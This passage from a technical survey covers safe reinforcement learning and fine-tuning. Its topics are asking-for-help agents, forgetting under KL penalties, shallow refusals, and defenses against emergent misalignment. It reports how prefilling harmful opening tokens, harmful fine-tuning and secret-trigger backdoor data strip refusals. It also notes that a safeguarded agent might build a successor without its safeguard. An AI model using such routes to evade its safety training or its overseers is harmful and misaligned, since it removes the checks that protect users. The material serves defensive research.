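Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) later extended the idea of asking for help in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which avoids the intractable Bayesian calculation. Their agent consults a mentor when its situation is, by a measure of similarity, unlike any it has seen. They proved that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero, even when some mistakes are permanent. The proof assumes that lessons carry over between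 similar situations, and its bound weakens quickly as the number of values needed to describe a situation, n, increases. The bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a Bayesian predictor's allowance for unprecedented change as a safeguard. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's starting beliefs allow for a reward as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore has little to gain from change and much to lose. When something simple and unprecedented happens, the predictor must give some probability to the world changing for the worse, for the same reason that Cohen and colleagues' predictor must allow for people suddenly changing their behaviour. With L = 1,000,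 a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to lower the agent's expected value to −1, at which point a trusted mentor takes over.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if L is large enough, the agent's own optimization never causes a simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit needed to describe the event doubles the L required. The agent still learns to do about as well as its best mentor, and it consults the mentors less and less often. But nobody can compute this agent exactly either, and it guards against beneficial novelty as much as harmful novelty. It might also build a successor without the safeguard, and a mentor who took over the original might be unable to stop the successor.

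## Forgetting and the loss of safety training

Even with a perfect reward, fine-tuning can damage abilities that the reward does not cover. When developers train a chat model on chemistry questions, for example, each update also changes weights that the model uses to write code and to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

A KL penalty might reduce forgetting by discouraging the model from moving away from the reference model, which still has the old abilities. Developers usually compute the penalty on the training prompts, which here are all about chemistry, so it can protect other behaviour only if a policy that changes little on chemistry also changes little elsewhere.

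### Distance on the new task predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers from an outside source. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. They ran both methods with many settings, then tested the models on unrelated tasks, such as coding and general knowledge for the language model and opening drawers for the robot.

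Scores on the older tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved under reinforcement learning, but they fell under supervised fine-tuning. The drop was sharpest when the new skill was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss on the older tasks.

Shenfeld and colleagues needed many runs trained to completion to find the cause, so they switched to a small image classifier. They first trained it on pictures of digits and clothes, then on digits alone. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as a correct label, so many different policies could be perfect. When they plotted the loss of accuracy on clothes against the KL divergence from the starting network, measured on digits, the runs from both methods fell on one curve, which explained 96% of the variation. In the language models, a curve of the same form explained 71%.

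The divergence in these plots is KL(ρ, π), which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. It is large when the policy stops giving responses that the reference model often gave, a change that barely affects KL(π, ρ). Even so, KL(π, ρ) explained 93% of the variation in the classifier. Total variation distance explained 80%, and measures of change in the weights or internal activations explained between 34% and 58%.

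To test whether distance matters in itself, the researchers found the perfectly accurate labels closest to the starting network's own answers and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. So the advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from the solution it reaches, which supervised fine-tuning can also reach with the right examples.

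### Why the model's own samples keep it close

Suppose the classifier, shown a 4, answers "4" 60% of the time, each other even digit 5% of the time, and an odd digit 20% of the time. Reinforcement learning samples these answers and reinforces the even ones. As explained earlier, the even answers ideally keep their old proportions under a pass-or-fail reward, so "4" ends at 75% and each other even digit at about 6%. In supervised fine-tuning, the network copies the labels in its examples. If they label every even digit 0, the network ends up always answering "0" when shown a 4. Both networks are always right, but KL(π, ρ) is 0.22 nats after reinforcement learning and 3.0 nats after supervised fine-tuning.

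More generally, let S be the set of correct answers and ρ_S the reference model restricted to S and renormalized. For any policy that gives only correct answers,

KL(π, ρ) = KL(π, ρ_S) + log(1/ρ(S)).

The last term is the same for all such policies, and the other term is zero only when π equals ρ_S. The nearest perfect policy is therefore the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the nearest perfect policy that the model can represent. The proof assumes that the policies form a convex family, which is not generally true of neural networks. In the multiplication experiments, shared weights did change the odds between accepted answers. The theorem also concerns KL(π, ρ), whereas KL(ρ, π) best predicted forgetting.

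Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in that it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To test which difference explains the reduced forgetting, the researchers tried a method that reinforced the model's own correct answers and ignored its wrong ones. This caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that learned from right and wrong answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

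### Later tests of the relation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2025) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They tested older abilities, including refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals. Removing a KL penalty of β = 0.05 made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on following instructions. This suggests laboratories lose little protection against forgetting when they drop the penalty from training with verifiable rewards.

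The link between forgetting and KL divergence was weaker than in *RL's Razor*. Across all measurements, the correlation between KL(ρ, π) and forgetting was 0.52. The table shows part of the data, for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Losses are average drops in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Training method | KL, general knowledge | Loss elsewhere | KL, arithmetic puzzles | Loss elsewhere |
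|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the starting model's own correct answers | 3.0 | 14.0 | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Supervised, on a larger model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

On each task, GRPO moved the model least and caused the least forgetting. But of the two supervised methods, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting on both tasks. Divergence figures also aren't comparable across tasks, since a divergence of 34.9 on puzzles came with almost no forgetting, while a divergence of 3.0 on general knowledge came with a 14-point loss. A developer could use KL divergence to compare runs on one task, but not to set a limit safe for every task.

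The first row also shows that samples from the starting model are not enough to prevent forgetting. When Chen and colleagues instead generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning caused little or no forgetting.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting blamed on supervised fine-tuning comes from the training settings. They taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use tools in two supervised runs. The run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.0 points lower on tool use but kept 9.3 points more of the older abilities. They also repeated one of Chen and colleagues' worst cases, in which Llama 3.1 8B trained on general knowledge. With gentler settings, supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO on the new task and caused essentially no forgetting. These results weaken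 the case that a model must learn from its own samples to avoid forgetting. They are still consistent with the relation between forgetting and KL divergence, because gentler training may also keep a model's outputs closer to the original.

Training a model on its own samples doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the original, either. In self-distillation, a model generates answers and learns to match, at every token, the probabilities of a copy that sees extra information, such as a worked solution. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, used this method to train a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. The most stable version ended with 9.9% accuracy on tool use, and another collapsed to near zero on everything. The model trained with GRPO finished above the original in every category. The self-distilled models had moved further from the original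 in both weights and responses, which fits the idea that distance matters more than the source of the data.

Two papers from 2026 add some support. In *GFT*, supervised fine-tuning produced the largest divergence on the training data and the most forgetting. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, training on examples written by a large Qwen3 model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen3 model, whose answers were probably more like those examples.

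An apparent counterexample comes from *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), in which a policy trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its older abilities than a supervised one despite a larger KL divergence. However, the paper did not test the same relation, because it started the reinforcement learning from the supervised model and measured KL divergence on the older tasks.

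### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

Refusals used to be especially easy to remove because they depended on a few opening words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate fell to 2.1%, so safety training could succeed by changing only the first few words of an answer.

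Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base versions of a model token by token on harmful answers. The KL divergence between them was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Ordinary training does little to change the later tokens because once a policy always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training never penalizes what would come next. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time.

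Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the chat model's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and changed the first tokens most. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a loss that holds those tokens near the original model. For each token in a training answer, let w be its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the original model. The new loss multiplies the ordinary update for that token by

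2 / (1 + w^β),

where β now depends on the token's position. They set it to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four, and 0.1 for the rest. At the start of training, w is 1 and the factor is also 1. By the time a token is ten times as probable as it was originally, the factor is 0.02 at β = 2 but still 0.89 at β = 0.1.

The table shows how often Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on different datasets.

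| Training data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the new loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| Examples of an assistant that always obeys | 0% | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmful answers after a secret trigger (tested with the trigger) | 1.7% | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School arithmetic | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

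The new loss barely hurt performance on the harmless tasks, except that Llama's arithmetic accuracy rose to 37.4% instead of 41.7%. A Gemma model had no such shortfall.

Unlike PPO clipping, this loss measures change from a fixed model, but the factor never reaches zero. If every training answer to a request began with the same harmful words, the loss would still be lowest when the model gave those words all the probability. A longer run would therefore probably learn them, so the loss delays this failure but doesn't prevent it.

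Another approach is to train models to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal. When they again supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged version of DPO that nearly tripled the suppression of unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens compared with ordinary DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a strong internal signal that a response is harmful when the markers that normally open an assistant's turn are inserted partway through it. Models may therefore still detect harm at a point where they no longer refuse.

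### A KL term against emergent misalignment

Narrow fine-tuning can also produce new misbehaviour on unrelated topics, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment in 2025. They reported that models trained to write insecure code suggested self-harm and expressed racist views when people asked ordinary questions.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL term could stop emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. The loss was the ordinary supervised loss plus 0.1 times the KL divergence from the original model, computed on the same training examples. A judge model scored answers to general questions and to questions on the training topic. Harmful answers on the training topic count as successful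 learning here, because they show that the safeguard lets a customer's data have its intended effect. The table gives averages over the four topics, with one run per topic.

| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, training topic | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| No safeguard | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL term on the training examples | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
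| 5% added data, general prompts with the original model's answers | 1.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% |
| 5% added data, selected to counter misalignment | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The KL term removed about 92% of the broad misalignment, but it also nearly halved what the model learned from the training data.

The fourth row shows what happens when the prompts change. The KL divergence from the reference model to the policy on a prompt is

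KL(ρ, π) = Σ ρ(y) · log ρ(y) − Σ ρ(y) · log π(y).

The first sum does not depend on the policy, and the second, with its minus sign, is the supervised loss on answers drawn from the reference model. Training on the original model's answers to general prompts is therefore equivalent to a KL term measured on those prompts, apart from sampling noise. This training prevented almost as much broad misalignment as the KL term on the training examples and did not reduce performance on the training topic, but it resulted in far more incoherent answers. The comparison is rough because the two terms also differ in strength and perhaps in direction.

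For the last row of the table, Kaczér and colleagues chose general answers that were much less likely under deliberately misaligned models than under the aligned model, and removed refusals. They recommend this method overall.

They also measured how the KL term affects learning on harmless tasks. One task was to simplify algebra in which the operation symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, while the model trained with the KL term stayed at 0% to 1%, no better than before training. The size of the penalty alone does not easily explain this. If the loss and the penalty have equal weight at each token, then even when the reference model gives the correct token a probability of one in a million, the best balance between them raises it to about 68%. The penalty may have slowed learning too much for the length of the run, or the code may have given it more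 weight than this calculation assumes.

On more realistic tasks, the KL term lowered accuracy only slightly or not at all. Accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, was 44.6% with the KL term, compared with 41.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. When a smaller model learned school arithmetic by GRPO, the term lowered its accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%.

The protection may not last once the KL penalty is removed. According to Kaczér and colleagues, a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues found that misalignment still spread after a small amount of further training without the penalty. Emergent misalignment is also sensitive to details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover after a few good examples, but the effect mostly disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths of the responses. A safeguard that works on one dataset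 may therefore do worse on another that looks similar.

### What the penalty leaves out and what it preserves

Written with its prompts, the penalty is

β · E_{x∼D}[ KL( π(·|x), ρ(·|x) ) ],

where D is the collection of prompts on which developers compute it. A prompt outside D adds nothing to the penalty, however much the policy changes there. Any protection on that prompt comes from the way changes spread through shared weights. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that this spread is fairly predictable in ordinary training, but training data can also teach a model to treat similar prompts differently. After ordinary fine-tuning on the data with a secret trigger, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 7.6% of harmful requests without the trigger and 90.9% with it. A KL measurement on ordinary harmful requests would have missed most of that change.

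The same limit applies within a response. If developers compute the penalty only on complete refusals, it does not constrain how the model would continue a response that begins harmfully.

Developers can add prompts for each behaviour they want to keep, but they have to think of it first. A small selection may represent many abilities. Joshi and colleagues arrived at the same training settings for the 7-billion-parameter model whether they used all nine of their tests or only those of general knowledge, mathematics and refusals. But all nine were standard benchmarks, and a rare behaviour that none of them measures could still disappear.

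The penalty preserves whatever the reference model does on the prompts it covers, including its mistakes. Llama 2 7B Chat tended to continue a harmful answer once the answer had begun, and Qi and colleagues fixed this by moving the model away from its original behaviour at those points. A strong KL penalty towards the original model on the same partial answers would have made this fix harder. To make such a fix under a penalty, developers would have to leave those prompts out of D or correct the reference model first.
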